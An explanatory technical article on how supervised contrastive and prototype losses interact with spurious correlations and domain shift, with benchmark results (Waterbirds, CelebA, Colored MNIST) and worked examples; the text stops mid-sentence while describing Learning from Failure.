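# Prototype and contrastive losses for domain generalisation under spurious correlations

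## Spurious correlations and how robustness to them is measured

A spurious correlation is a link between an input property and the label that holds in the training data but not elsewhere. The standard example is Waterbirds, a dataset with 4,795 training images, each showing a waterbird or a landbird. About 95% of the birds appear in front of their usual background, so a model can classify most images correctly from the water or trees alone. Only 56 training images show the rarest combination, a waterbird on land. Researchers have proposed prototype and contrastive losses to reduce reliance on such correlations. These training objectives make a network's internal representations of same-class images more similar, whatever the background. Average accuracy is a poor measure of whether they help, because it can be high even when a model fails on the rare combinations.

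### Average and worst-group performance

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made Waterbirds by cutting birds out of an existing photograph collection and pasting them onto scenes of ocean, lake or forest. Waterbirds and landbirds each appear on both water and land, which gives four groups of very unequal size. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, count 3,498 training images of landbirds on land, or 73% of the training set. Because 95% of each kind of bird appears on its matching background, there must be about 1,060 waterbirds on water and about 180 landbirds on water.

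When Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 (a common image network, pretrained on other photographs) in the ordinary way, it reached 97.3% accuracy on average and 60.0% in its worst group. The average stays high because waterbirds on land are only 1.2% of the training data, so getting 40% of them wrong lowers it by less than half a percentage point, and getting all of them wrong would lower it by only 1.2 points. The test set places half of each class on each background so that the rare groups are large enough to measure. Because these proportions differ from those in the training set, the average weights each group's accuracy by the group's share of the training set.

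Some vocabulary makes this exact. A classifier network has two parts. The encoder is everything up to the last layer, and it turns an input into a vector of numbers called its features; the last layer turns the features into a score for each class. Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), picks the parameters that minimise the average loss over the training examples, where the loss $\ell$ is a penalty for a wrong or unsure prediction. A spurious attribute $a$ is a property of the input that goes with the label $y$ in training but does not determine it, such as the background. A group $g$ consists of all examples that share one label and one value of the spurious attribute. In the notation of Zhang, Sohoni and colleagues (2022), in *Correct-N-Contrast*, the average loss and the worst-group loss of a model $f$ are

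$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{avg}}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y,a)\sim P}\,[\ell(f(x),y)]$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{wg}}(f) = \max_{g}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y,a)\sim P_g}\,[\ell(f(x),y)]$$

where $P$ is the distribution of the data and $P_g$ the distribution within group $g$. ERM minimises the first quantity, estimated on the training set. Worst-group accuracy is the counterpart of the second: the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. Examples whose attribute points to the wrong class, such as the 56 waterbirds on land, are conflicting examples, and a model that uses the attribute to predict the label relies on a shortcut.

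Yang and colleagues give a formula for what the attribute contributes. They treat an input $x$ as a set of core features $x_{\text{core}}$, which belong to the class, together with the attribute $a$, and rewrite the probability of the label with Bayes' rule:

$$P(y\mid x) = \frac{P(x_{\text{core}}\mid y)}{P(x_{\text{core}})}\cdot\frac{P(a\mid y,x_{\text{core}})}{P(a\mid x_{\text{core}})}\cdot P(y)$$

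The middle factor exceeds one when the attribute is more common with label $y$ than without it, and it then raises the confidence in $y$. If the core features fully determine the label, the middle factor equals one for the true label, and a perfect classifier does not need the background. This is the case in Waterbirds, where the species determines the label. Models presumably learn the shortcut there because the background is easier to fit and because the 56 exceptions carry little weight in an average.

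### Subpopulation shift and domain generalisation

The literature on robustness mixes two settings that differ in what changes between training and use. In one, called subpopulation shift, the distribution $P_g$ within each group stays the same and only the group proportions change. The training data follow the mixture $\sum_g \alpha_g P_g$, and the data in use follow $\sum_g \beta_g P_g$, where the weights $\beta_g$ are unknown. A model's expected loss on any such mixture is a weighted average of its group losses, so it is at most the worst-group loss, which it reaches when all the weight is on the worst group. Minimising the worst-group loss therefore minimises the highest expected loss that any change of proportions can produce.

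Yang and colleagues distinguish four ways in which such a shift can do harm. Besides spurious correlation, they list attribute imbalance, where some attribute values are rare; class imbalance, where some labels are rare; and attribute generalisation, where some attribute values appear when the model is used but never in training. Attribute generalisation is close to the other setting.

That other setting is domain generalisation, where the model must work on a source of data it was not trained on. A domain is a source with its own distribution, such as photographs, sketches or one hospital. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) gives the learner labelled examples from several domains and tests it on another, from which it has no examples, labelled or unlabelled. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (Nguyen,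 Tran and colleagues, 2026) still uses this set-up. Good performance on the worst training group does not guarantee good performance on the test domain, which is not among the training groups. Every method has to assume that something stays constant across domains, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz stress that nobody can test this assumption in advance.

Not every change of domain involves a spurious correlation, but the one in Colored MNIST does. Arjovsky and colleagues introduced this dataset in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) to test a method of the same name (IRM), which looks for features on which the same last layer is best in every training domain. The task is to decide whether a handwritten digit is below five, and every image is red or green. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) describes how the dataset is built. Each image's final label is its true label, flipped with probability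 0.25. Its colour is chosen to match the final label, then swapped with probability 0.2 in the first training domain, 0.1 in the second and 0.9 in the test domain. The shape of the digit therefore agrees with the final label 75% of the time in every domain, while the colour agrees with it 80% and 90% of the time in the two training domains and 10% of the time in the test domain.

*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reduces the problem to two bits, one for shape and one for colour. Pooled over the two training domains, colour agrees with the label 85% of the time. When shape and colour disagree, the odds that colour is right are 0.85 × 0.25 to 0.15 × 0.75, or nearly two to one. The predictor with the fewest training errors therefore uses colour alone and scores 85% in training but 10% at test, whereas a predictor that used only shape would score 75% in both. The label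 noise makes this a harsher case than Waterbirds, because relying on colour minimises the expected training error even for a learner with unlimited data.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz measured almost exactly this. ERM scored 10.0% when they held out the domain with the reversed colours, but 72.7% and 73.2% when they held out either of the others. In those two runs, the training data included the reversed domain, so colour agreed with the label only about half the time overall and there was no shortcut to learn. A domain shift is therefore also a spurious correlation when the attribute predicts the label in the pooled training data and that relation changes in the new domain. Photographs and sketches of the same objects look different, but the style of an image probably carries little information about what it depicts.

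This can happen without any change in the labelling rule. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) includes a version of Colored MNIST without label noise, in which the colours start out random and a selection step decides which images to keep. After selection, 90%, 80% and 10% of the label-1 images in the three domains are green, but the probability of the label given the image is the same in all three. Waterbirds also has this structure.

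### The benchmarks

CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces with 162,770 training images, is a larger dataset with the same kind of problem as Waterbirds. The label is hair colour, blond or dark, and the spurious attribute is gender. Blond men form the smallest group, with 1,387 images, or 0.9% of the training set. The ERM model of Sagawa and colleagues had an accuracy of 94.8% on average and 41.1% on its worst group.

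CivilComments is a text dataset in which a model must label online comments as toxic or not. Eight attributes record which demographic identities each comment mentions. Yang and colleagues' version has 148,304 training comments, with 1,003 in the smallest group. They list Waterbirds and CelebA as having a spurious correlation, but not CivilComments, where they find attribute imbalance and class imbalance. A gain on CivilComments may therefore come more from rebalancing the data than from removing a shortcut.

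For domain generalisation, most comparisons use image collections from DomainBed, the test suite that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz released. Four of them matter here.

| Benchmark | Domains | Classes | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | art, cartoons, photos, sketches | 7 | 9,991 |
| OfficeHome | art, clipart, product images, real photos | 65 | 15,588 |
| TerraIncognita | wildlife photos from camera traps at four locations | 10 | 24,788 |
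| DomainNet | clipart, infographics, paintings, quick drawings, real photos, sketches | 345 | 586,575 |

In leave-one-domain-out tests of domain generalisation, researchers train on all domains but one, measure accuracy on the held-out domain, repeat this for every domain and report the mean. The mean can hide large differences between domains. ERM averages 85.7% on PACS, but its accuracy is 97.8% on photos and 77.9% on cartoons. On DomainNet, its accuracy ranges from 60.6% on real photos to 12.8% on quick drawings. On Colored MNIST, two results near 73% and one of 10% average 52.0%. Researchers studying subpopulation shift instead report the lowest accuracy across groups, so a three-point gain in their results is not comparable to a three-point gain in domain generalisation.

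### Group DRO

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) trains on the worst-group loss directly, and for that it needs a group label on every training example. It serves as the reference point for methods that have less information. The algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues keeps a weight for each group. At every step it

1. draws a training example and computes its loss;
2. multiplies the weight of the example's group by the exponential of that loss times a step size, and rescales all the weights to sum to one;
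3. updates the network with the example's gradient, multiplied by the weight of its group.

Groups with a high loss gain weight and dominate the updates until their loss falls.

With standard settings, the new objective raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 60.0% to 76.9% but left it at 41.1% on CelebA. The gains were limited because a large network can fit every training image, including the conflicting ones. The ERM models already had at least 99.9% training accuracy in every group. A model with near-zero training loss is near-optimal for both the average and the worst group, so the new objective can correct almost nothing. The models fail to generalise from the few conflicting training examples to new ones.

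Group DRO therefore needs strong regularisation, which stops the network from fitting the training set perfectly. On Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues raised the penalty on large weights to 10,000 times its usual strength. Group DRO then reached 84.6% accuracy on the worst group, while ERM under the same penalty fell to 21.3%, because the network could no longer fit every example and its errors fell mainly on the rare groups. Adding a term to the loss proportional to $1/\sqrt{n_g}$, for a group of $n_g$ examples, put more emphasis on small groups during training and raised Group DRO's worst-group accuracy to 90.5%.

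Their last comparison tuned every method over a grid of settings:

| Worst-group accuracy (%) | ERM | Equal sampling of groups | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7 | 88.0 | 91.4 |
| CelebA | 47.8 | 83.3 | 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 66.4 | 64.8 | 77.7 |

MultiNLI is a text dataset where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and the spurious attribute is the presence of negation words. On the two image datasets, sampling all groups equally often gives more than four fifths of the gain, so most of the benefit there comes from knowing the groups. On MultiNLI, equal sampling does worse than ERM, and the worst-case objective matters there. The ERM baseline also changes with tuning, from 60.0% to 63.7% on Waterbirds in this paper alone, and it differs between papers.

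Group DRO's gain in worst-group accuracy came with a loss in average accuracy, which fell on Waterbirds from 97.0% with ERM to 93.5% with group DRO. Yang and colleagues, who trained more than 10,000 models with 20 algorithms, also report a trade-off between worst-group accuracy and worst-case precision. Precision is the share of a model's predictions of a class that are correct.

### How much a method knows about the groups

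Labelling the group of every training example is expensive, and often nobody knows the spurious attribute beforehand. Most later methods therefore claim to work without group labels in training. These methods still differ in how much access they have to group labels, and their results are comparable only when that access is the same.

- **No group labels.** The method has class labels only, for training and for tuning. Yang and colleagues found that choosing a model by its accuracy on the worst class, which requires no group labels, is surprisingly effective.
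- **Validation groups for tuning.** Training ignores the groups, but a separate validation set carries group labels, and researchers use its worst-group accuracy to choose settings and the moment to stop.
- **Validation groups for fitting.** Part of the model itself learns from those labels. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ProME*, train an encoder with class labels only, then fit a new last layer on group-balanced validation data (a last-layer refit), and use the same labels to choose among encoders.
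- **Training groups.** Every training example has a group label, as group DRO requires.

Access to validation labels can give a method a large advantage. On Waterbirds, the validation set has 1,199 images and, unlike the training set, puts half of each class on each background. If waterbirds are as common in it as in training, it holds roughly 140 waterbirds on land, more than twice the 56 in the whole training set. A method that fits parameters on this set learns from more conflicting examples than group DRO does. Sagawa and colleagues balanced the set to compare methods under stable settings, and they caution that tuning for the worst group would be harder and noisier on a validation set as skewed as the training data.

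A similar problem arises in domain generalisation, where researchers can choose a method's settings using data from the training domains or from the test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared the two approaches on Colored MNIST, with a random search of 20 settings per method. On the domain with reversed colours, IRM scored 10.1% with settings chosen on held-back training-domain data and 65.2% with settings chosen on the test domain; ERM scored 10.0% and 30.0% respectively. They call selection on the test domain an oracle and do not accept it as a valid benchmark, because it relies on labelled data from the domain that is supposed to be unseen.

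## The contrastive and prototype losses, and why they can keep the shortcut

In their basic form, the supervised contrastive loss and the prototype loss use class labels but not group labels. Both pull the examples of a class together in feature space. If they succeeded completely, a waterbird on land would have the same features as a waterbird on water, and the last layer could not use the background. But both losses average over the training examples of a class, and in Waterbirds 95% of those examples share a background.

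### The supervised contrastive loss

Khosla, Teterwak and colleagues (2020), in *Supervised Contrastive Learning*, adapted a loss from self-supervised learning, where a network learns features without labels by matching two altered copies of the same image. Their version (SupCon) also matches different images of the same class. For a batch of $N$ images, they make two randomly altered copies of each and pass all $2N$ copies through the encoder and then a small projection network. The output for copy $i$ is a vector $z_i$ of 128 numbers, scaled to length one. After training, they discard the projection network, freeze the encoder and fit a linear last layer with cross-entropy, the usual classification loss.

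Each copy serves in turn as the anchor. Its positives $P(i)$ are all other copies of the same class, its negatives are the copies of other classes, and $A(i)$ contains both. The loss for anchor $i$ is

$$\mathcal{L}_i = -\frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{p\in P(i)} \log w_{ip}, \qquad w_{ip} = \frac{e^{z_i\cdot z_p/\tau}}{\sum_{a\in A(i)} e^{z_i\cdot z_a/\tau}}$$

The product $z_i\cdot z_p$ is the cosine similarity of the two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The fraction $w_{ip}$ is a softmax, which converts the anchor's similarities into shares that sum to one. Its negative logarithm is small when the positive has a large share, and the sum outside the logarithm averages this over all positives. When Khosla and colleagues moved that average inside the logarithm, accuracy on the ImageNet photograph collection fell from 78.7% to 67.4%.

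Scaling the vectors to length one stops the network from lowering the loss just by making them longer. It also makes similarity and distance interchangeable, because $\|z_i-z_p\|^2 = 2 - 2\,z_i\cdot z_p$ for unit vectors. Finally, the scaling makes difficult pairs contribute much more to the gradient than pairs the encoder already places correctly. Older losses that compare one positive and one negative at a time usually need a separate search for difficult pairs.

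A lower temperature $\tau$ makes the loss concentrate more on the most similar examples. If one negative has similarity 0.8 to the anchor and another has 0.2, the first gets about 3.3 times the weight of the second at $\tau=0.5$ and about 400 times at $\tau=0.1$, the value used in Khosla and colleagues' experiments.

A small case shows the loss at work. Let $z$ have one coordinate for the bird and one for the background, with the background twice as strong. A waterbird on water is then $(1,2)/\sqrt5$, a waterbird on land $(1,-2)/\sqrt5$, a landbird on water $(-1,2)/\sqrt5$ and a landbird on land $(-1,-2)/\sqrt5$. The anchor is a waterbird on water, the temperature is 0.5, and the batch holds one other example from each group:

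| Other example | Role | Similarity | exp(similarity/0.5) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| waterbird on water | positive | 1.0 | 7.39 | 66.3% |
| waterbird on land | positive | −0.6 | 0.30 | 2.7% |
| landbird on water | negative | 0.6 | 3.32 | 29.8% |
| landbird on land | negative | −1.0 | 0.14 | 1.2% |

The positives contribute $-\log 0.663 = 0.41$ and $-\log 0.027 = 3.61$, so the loss is their mean, 2.01. The loss would be 0.71 if both waterbirds coincided with the anchor and both landbirds lay opposite it. In the gradient, each positive attracts the anchor with a weight of $1/|P(i)|$ minus its share, and each negative repels it with a weight equal to its share. The waterbird on land therefore attracts the anchor with weight 0.47, and the landbird on water repels it with weight 0.30. Both reduce the background's influence, so with equal groups the loss weakens the shortcut.

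### The prototype loss

A prototype loss compares each example with one vector per class instead of with other examples. Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017), in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, used it for tasks in which a classifier must recognise new classes from a handful of examples. With $S_k$ the available examples of class $k$ and $f$ the encoder, the prototype and the class probabilities are

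$$c_k = \frac{1}{|S_k|}\sum_{x_i\in S_k} f(x_i), \qquad p(y=k\mid x) = \frac{\exp(-\|f(x)-c_k\|^2)}{\sum_{k'}\exp(-\|f(x)-c_{k'}\|^2)}$$

and the loss is $-\log p(y=k\mid x)$ for the true class. At each training step, the algorithm draws some examples to compute the prototypes and others to compute the loss. The mean is a natural choice because no other point has a smaller total squared distance to the examples of the class.

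Snell and colleagues chose squared distance because it clearly outperformed cosine similarity in their tests. When features and prototypes all have length one, the negative squared distance is $2f(x)\cdot c_k - 2$, so the formula is a softmax over cosine similarities with a temperature of 0.5. In general, expanding the square and dropping the term that is equal for all classes leaves a score of $2c_k\cdot f(x) - \|c_k\|^2$. This is a linear last layer whose weights are twice the class mean, so any background information in the mean is also in the classifier.

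The prototype loss takes less computation than the contrastive loss. Khosla and colleagues' largest batch had 6,144 images, or 12,288 copies, and comparing every anchor with every other copy takes about 151 million similarities. For the same batch, the prototype loss needs fewer than 25,000 with two classes and about 12 million with ImageNet's 1,000 classes. *A Survey of Deep Meta-Learning* (2020) also lists fewer pairwise comparisons as an advantage of prototypes. SupCon also takes more computation than ordinary training, according to *Supervision Accelerates Pre-training in Contrastive Semi-Supervised Learning of Visual Representations* (2020). But it doesn't require very large batches. With a batch of 256 and a memory of 8,192 stored vectors, Khosla and colleagues reached 79.1% on ImageNet, slightly more than with the batch of 6,144.

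The losses are closer in what they pull together than their formulas suggest. Averaging $z_i\cdot z_p$ over the positives gives the same number as multiplying $z_i$ by the mean of the positives, $\bar z_i$, so SupCon equals

$$\mathcal{L}_i = -\frac{z_i\cdot\bar z_i}{\tau} + \log\sum_{a\in A(i)}\exp(z_i\cdot z_a/\tau)$$

The first term of the contrastive loss pulls the anchor towards a class mean, as the prototype loss does, but its second term counts examples individually. A landbird on water whose embedding is close to those of the waterbirds therefore has a large effect on the second term, whereas in a prototype loss it only shifts the landbird mean slightly.

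### A class mean that contains the background

Suppose the features are (core, spurious), where the core coordinate is 1 for waterbirds and −1 for landbirds, and the spurious coordinate is $s$ for water and $-s$ for land. If 95% of each class is on its usual background, the waterbird prototype is

$$0.95\,(1,s) + 0.05\,(1,-s) = (1,\,0.9s)$$

and the landbird prototype is $(-1,-0.9s)$. Because the two have the same length, the classifier answers "waterbird" whenever the product of the features with $(1,0.9s)$ is positive. For a waterbird on water the product is $1+0.9s^2$, which is always positive. For a waterbird on land it is $1-0.9s^2$, which turns negative once $s$ exceeds $1/\sqrt{0.9}$, or about 1.05. A background signal only slightly stronger than the bird signal is thus enough to misclassify every conflicting example.

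At $s=2$, the classifier also assigns a very high probability to the wrong class. A waterbird on land has a squared distance of 14.44 to its own prototype and 4.04 to the landbird prototype, so the softmax gives the correct class a probability of about 3 in 100,000. Accuracy is 95% on data with the training proportions and zero in both rare groups. With equal groups, the prototypes are $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$, so the spurious coordinate no longer affects the classification and the error disappears for any $s$. Between these cases, when a share $q$ of examples is aligned, errors appear once $(2q-1)s^2$ exceeds 1. At $q=0.75$, this happens when $s$ is above 1.41.

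The encoder can also change $s$ during training, and raising it slightly from 0 lowers the average prototype loss. This is because the added background moves the aligned 95% of examples away from the wrong prototype, while only the conflicting 5% move noticeably away from their own. With a core strength of 1, the average loss is lowest at $s\approx0.65$, where the conflicting examples are still on the correct side. If the encoder extracts the bird only weakly, with a core strength of 0.3, the loss is lowest at $s\approx0.86$, where every conflicting example is on the wrong side. The harm from the shortcut therefore depends on how well the encoder extracts the core feature, and it may do so poorly early in training.

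SupCon also does much less to remove the shortcut when the groups are unequal. The features in this example are those of the small case, but the anchor, a waterbird on water, now has 20 positives and 20 negatives, with 19 of each on their usual background. The single waterbird on land attracts it with weight 0.048 instead of 0.47, and the single landbird on water repels it with weight 0.023 instead of 0.30. Collapsing each class to a point would lower the average loss by 1.30 in batches with equal groups, but by only 0.25 in batches with the 95% correlation, including the larger gain on the rare anchors. A network can therefore keep most of the shortcut and still have a loss close to the minimum.

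### Collapse in training and on new examples

Keeping the shortcut seems inconsistent with minimising SupCon. The loss is lowest when all examples of a class have the same features and the classes lie as far apart as possible, a state called class collapse. The features then cannot be used to tell waterbirds on land from waterbirds on water. Minimising the loss perfectly should therefore remove the background from the features, even if few training examples conflict with the shortcut.

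That holds for the training examples. In *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?*, Xue, Joshi and colleagues (2023) studied what happens on new ones, using a linear model and a variant of the supervised contrastive loss that penalises squared similarities instead of using a softmax. Their data have a class feature (such as dog or cat), a subclass feature (such as fluffy or not) and random noise in a very large number of dimensions. They prove that every minimiser of the loss maps all training examples of a class to the same point. Some minimisers still keep the subclass feature, so a linear classifier can predict the subclass of new examples almost perfectly from their learned representations.

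This is possible because, with many more dimensions than training examples, a model can respond to the subclass and use each training example's own noise to cancel that response. A new example has different noise, which doesn't cancel the response. For a shortcut, the subclass is the background, and the noise corresponds to incidental details of a photograph. A network can use these details to map each of the 56 waterbirds on land to the waterbird point without learning anything that applies to a new one. The ERM models of Sagawa and colleagues had a similar gap between training and test accuracy in the worst group.

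Xue and colleagues also found that, among all minimisers of the loss, the one with the smallest weights ignores the subclass completely. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, tends towards such simple solutions. In their simulation with 1,000 examples, the four combinations of class and subclass were well separated on test data after 45 passes through the training set, and the subclasses merged later. They regard this merging as a defect because it discards useful distinctions, but it would solve the problem when the subclass is a spurious attribute.

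But their proof assumes that all combinations of class and subclass are equally common, so knowing the subclass doesn't help predict the class. With a spurious correlation, keeping the weights small can mean relying on the background. Suppose a linear model must output 1 for every waterbird and −1 for every landbird, with a core strength of 1 and a background strength of 2. Using only the bird takes weights $(1,0)$, whose squares sum to 1. The weights $(0.2,0.4)$ fit all aligned examples, and their squares sum to only 0.2. They give a waterbird on land an output of −0.6, and the model must make up the missing 1.6 from details of that image. If there are few such images and their details are distinctive, memorising them adds less to the sum of squares than switching to the bird alone would. The model then fits every training example but fails on new waterbirds on land.

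Zhang and colleagues tested plain SupCon on Waterbirds by comparing their own contrastive method, which pairs images across inferred backgrounds, with a version that chose positives and negatives by class alone.

| | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 62.6% | 97.3% | 47.7% | 94.9% |
| Plain SupCon | 62.3% | 96.8% | 61.5% | 90.4% |

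On Waterbirds, the contrastive loss did not measurably change worst-group accuracy, and the features retained the background. Zhang and colleagues estimated the mutual information, which is zero when two quantities are independent, at 0.484 between features and background and 0.359 between features and class. Choosing pairs that differ in the inferred background raised worst-group accuracy to 88.5%, so most of that method's gain comes from the choice of pairs rather than the form of the loss.

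CelebA fits this pattern less well, since plain SupCon gained nearly 14 points over ERM there, although its average accuracy was 4.5 points lower. This variant appears to differ from the full method only in how it chooses pairs, so its training probably still included the cross-entropy term. It is therefore unclear how much of the gain comes from the contrastive loss rather than other training choices.

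### Why the choice of pairs matters

Earlier work on self-supervised learning had found that the value of a contrastive loss does not determine which features an encoder keeps. In *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021) studied InfoNCE, the loss that SupCon extends, where the only positive is another copy of the same image. They assumed that an image consists of independent, uniformly distributed features and that the number of negatives is unlimited. They proved that, for any one of these features, some encoder that discards the feature minimises the loss, and so does some encoder that preserves it.

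They then trained 33 encoders on synthetic images with ten colours, ten shapes and ten textures. Encoders with a lower loss made fewer errors on colour but more on shape and texture. Among seven encoders trained on photographs covered with copies of a handwritten digit, those with a lower loss recognised the digit better and the photographed object worse. Training at a high temperature favoured colour, while a low temperature favoured shape and texture at the expense of colour.

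A second proposition explains the trade-off. If the anchor, the positive and all the negatives share a feature, every encoder that minimises the loss discards that feature, because it cannot help tell them apart. For Waterbirds, this suggests comparing an anchor waterbird on water with landbirds on water. Plain SupCon mostly compares it with landbirds on land, which make up 95% of the landbirds in a random batch, and the background alone separates these from the anchor.

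Robinson and colleagues' remedy, implicit feature modification, makes the comparison harder in feature space. It lowers the anchor's similarity to the positive by a fixed amount $\varepsilon$, raises its similarity to every negative by the same amount, and averages the resulting loss with the original. On the synthetic images, this improved recognition of colour, shape and texture together at every temperature they tried. On a 100-class part of ImageNet, accuracy rose from 80.4% to 81.1%. The method is designed to preserve more features rather than remove a spurious one. It could help a later classifier recognise the bird, but the background would remain available to that classifier too. Robinson and colleagues did not measure worst-group accuracy.

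Lee, Kim and Lee (2024), in *DomCLP*, apply a similar analysis to unlabelled images from several domains. They write each feature vector as a common part $c$ plus a domain part $d$. For a negative $k$ from another domain with nearly the same content as anchor $i$, the similarity that the loss tries to lower is roughly

$$(c_i+d_i)\cdot(c_i+d_k) = \|c_i\|^2 + c_i\cdot(d_i+d_k) + d_i\cdot d_k$$

The encoder can lower the contrastive loss by shrinking the features that domains share or by pushing domain-specific features in opposite directions, so it gives more weight to style and less to content. One remedy is to draw negatives only from the anchor's own domain. SupCon removes part of this problem by using class labels to treat images of the same class from other domains as positives.

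### Margins and weights for pairs

Barbano, Dufumier and colleagues (2022), in *Unbiased Supervised Contrastive Learning*, locate a weakness in SupCon's denominator, where each positive competes with the other positives as well as with the negatives. At the optimum, all positives must then be equally similar to the anchor. They suspect that training mostly satisfies this demand on the many positives that share the anchor's background and neglects the rest. Their alternative, ε-SupInfoNCE, compares each positive with the negatives alone. With $s_p$ for the anchor's similarity to positive $p$ and $s_n$ for its similarity to negative $n$, the loss is

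$$-\sum_{p}\log\frac{\exp(s_p)}{\exp(s_p-\epsilon)+\sum_n\exp(s_n)}$$

The margin $\epsilon$ asks for every positive to be more similar to the anchor than every negative by at least that amount.

A margin does not rule out a shortcut. All positives can be closer than all negatives while those on the anchor's background are closest of all. Barbano and colleagues therefore add a regulariser called FairKL, which compares the distances from the anchor to positives with the same attribute (mean $\mu_b$, variance $\sigma_b^2$) and to positives with a different one (mean $\mu_{b'}$, variance $\sigma_{b'}^2$):

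$$\frac12\left[\frac{(\mu_b-\mu_{b'})^2}{\sigma_{b'}^2} + r - 1 - \log r\right], \qquad r = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_{b'}^2}$$

This is zero when both the means and the variances match. Computing it requires each training example's attribute, or an estimate of it.

Their main test was Biased-MNIST, where each digit has an associated background colour that appears in training with a probability between 0.99 and 0.999. In the test set, the colour is unrelated to the digit. The table gives test accuracy in percent:

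| Probability of the associated colour | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.995 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 11.8 | 62.5 | 79.5 | 90.8 |
| SupCon with a margin | 24.4 | 74.4 | 84.1 | 91.1 |
| ε-SupInfoNCE | 33.2 | 73.9 | 83.7 | 91.2 |
| Cross-entropy + FairKL | 79.9 | 93.9 | 94.9 | 95.9 |
| ε-SupInfoNCE + FairKL | 90.5 | 96.2 | 97.0 | 97.9 |

Removing the competition among positives helped only at the strongest correlation, where the results also varied by more than three points between runs. FairKL made a much larger difference, even with ordinary cross-entropy, so most of the improvement comes from using the attribute labels. The contrastive loss adds about 11 points at the strongest correlation and two at the weakest. The cross-entropy figures in the first row come from an earlier paper, so small differences from that row are weak evidence. Where the attribute was unknown, Barbano and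 colleagues estimated it with a second network that relies on texture. This gave 35.7% accuracy on a set of difficult natural photographs, compared with 30.5% for ordinary training.

SupCon gives every positive the same weight. *SpurCon* (Nadir, Levi and colleagues, 2026) instead sorts the positives into sets, averages within each set and adds the averages with chosen weights. The highest weight goes to pairs that share the class and an identifier, such as the patient or the bird species, but differ in the spurious attribute. In the worked example, giving equal weight to two sets, one for each background, would move the point of attraction from $(1,0.9s)$ to $(1,0)$. This holds however rare the conflicting examples are, provided that each batch contains some.

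Nadir and colleagues predict the attribute from a small number of expert-labelled images and train only a small network on top of a frozen encoder. On Waterbirds, their method reached 87.1% worst-group accuracy, compared with 58.1% for a linear classifier on the same frozen features. Weighting the linear classifier's training examples to balance the predicted groups raised its worst-group accuracy to 79.4%, so about 21 of the 29 points of improvement do not require a contrastive loss.

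## Inferring groups when the spurious attribute is not labelled

FairKL and SpurCon need the spurious attribute of each training example, or a guess at it. Without labels for the attribute, an algorithm can guess which examples conflict with the spurious correlation and form a pseudo-group for each combination of class and guess. Most such algorithms start from a model trained with ERM, either briefly or with strong regularisation. They assume this model has learned little besides the shortcut, so they use its mistakes or features to identify the conflicting examples.

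Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Failure*, tested when this assumption holds. They coloured handwritten digits so that colour matched the digit in 99% of training images, then measured accuracy on images whose colour was unrelated to the digit. A network trained to name the digit scored 50.3%, compared with 96.4% for one trained on data without the correlation. When the task was to name the colour, the same correlation barely reduced accuracy. The shortcut hurt accuracy only when it was easier to learn than the intended feature. In that case, the loss on aligned examples fell quickly to near zero, while the loss on conflicting examples rose at first and fell only later.

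### Mistakes on the training set

The simplest rule uses the examples that a model gets wrong early in training. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice* (JTT), train an ERM model for $T$ epochs, or passes through the data, and collect every training example the model misclassifies. They then train a second model on a dataset that contains each of these examples $\lambda$ times and all others once. On Waterbirds, they chose $T=60$ and $\lambda=100$, and worst-group accuracy rose from 72.6% with ERM to 86.7% with JTT.

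Liu and colleagues also checked which groups the misclassified examples came from. The first model misclassified 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, and these made up 19.1% of its errors. Together with the rates they give for the other groups, this implies roughly the following counts:

| Group | Images | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on land (conflicting) | 56 | 49 | 7 |
| Landbird on water (conflicting) | 184 | 68 | 116 |
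| Waterbird on water (aligned) | 1,057 | 136 | 921 |
| Landbird on land (aligned) | 3,498 | 4 | 3,494 |

The rule found 117 of the 240 conflicting images, about half. It flagged only 3% of the aligned images, but there are 19 times as many of those, so it raised 140 false alarms, more than its correct detections. At an error rate of 5.3% on the aligned images, there would be 240 false alarms, as many as there are conflicting images. At 10%, there would be 456, and even a rule that caught 90% of the conflicting images would be wrong about two thirds of the images it flagged.

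JTT can tolerate wrong guesses because it only needs a better mixture of groups. In the second training set, about 75% of the waterbirds and 64% of the landbirds are on water, compared with 95% and 5% before, so the background only weakly predicts the class. The waterbirds on water that are flagged by mistake also help, since waterbirds are only 23% of the original data. Removing them from the flagged set lowered worst-group accuracy to 80.7%, while replacing each flagged image with a random one from the same group lowered it by only 0.7 points. Contrastive methods use the guesses to choose individual pairs, so a wrong guess can produce a pair with the same background, although Correct-N-Contrast tolerates some wrong pseudo-groups.

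The choice of $T$ needs more care. If the first model trains until it fits every image, there are no mistakes to collect. On Waterbirds, JTT worked well when the first model trained for 40 to 60 epochs and worse outside that range. Updating the flagged set every 10 epochs from the second model's mistakes reduced worst-group accuracy to 77.1%, perhaps because that model was already learning the rare groups.

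Learning from Failure (LfF), the method of Nam and colleagues, avoids a single stopping time by training two networks together. The first minimises $(1-p^q)/q$, where $p$ is the probability it gives the correct class and $q$ is a setting between 0 and 1. The gradient of this loss is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by $p^q$. At $q=0.5$, an example with $p=0.9$ keeps 95% of its gradient and one with $p=0.1$ keeps 32%, so the network concentrates on examples it already classifies well. The second network gives each example the weight

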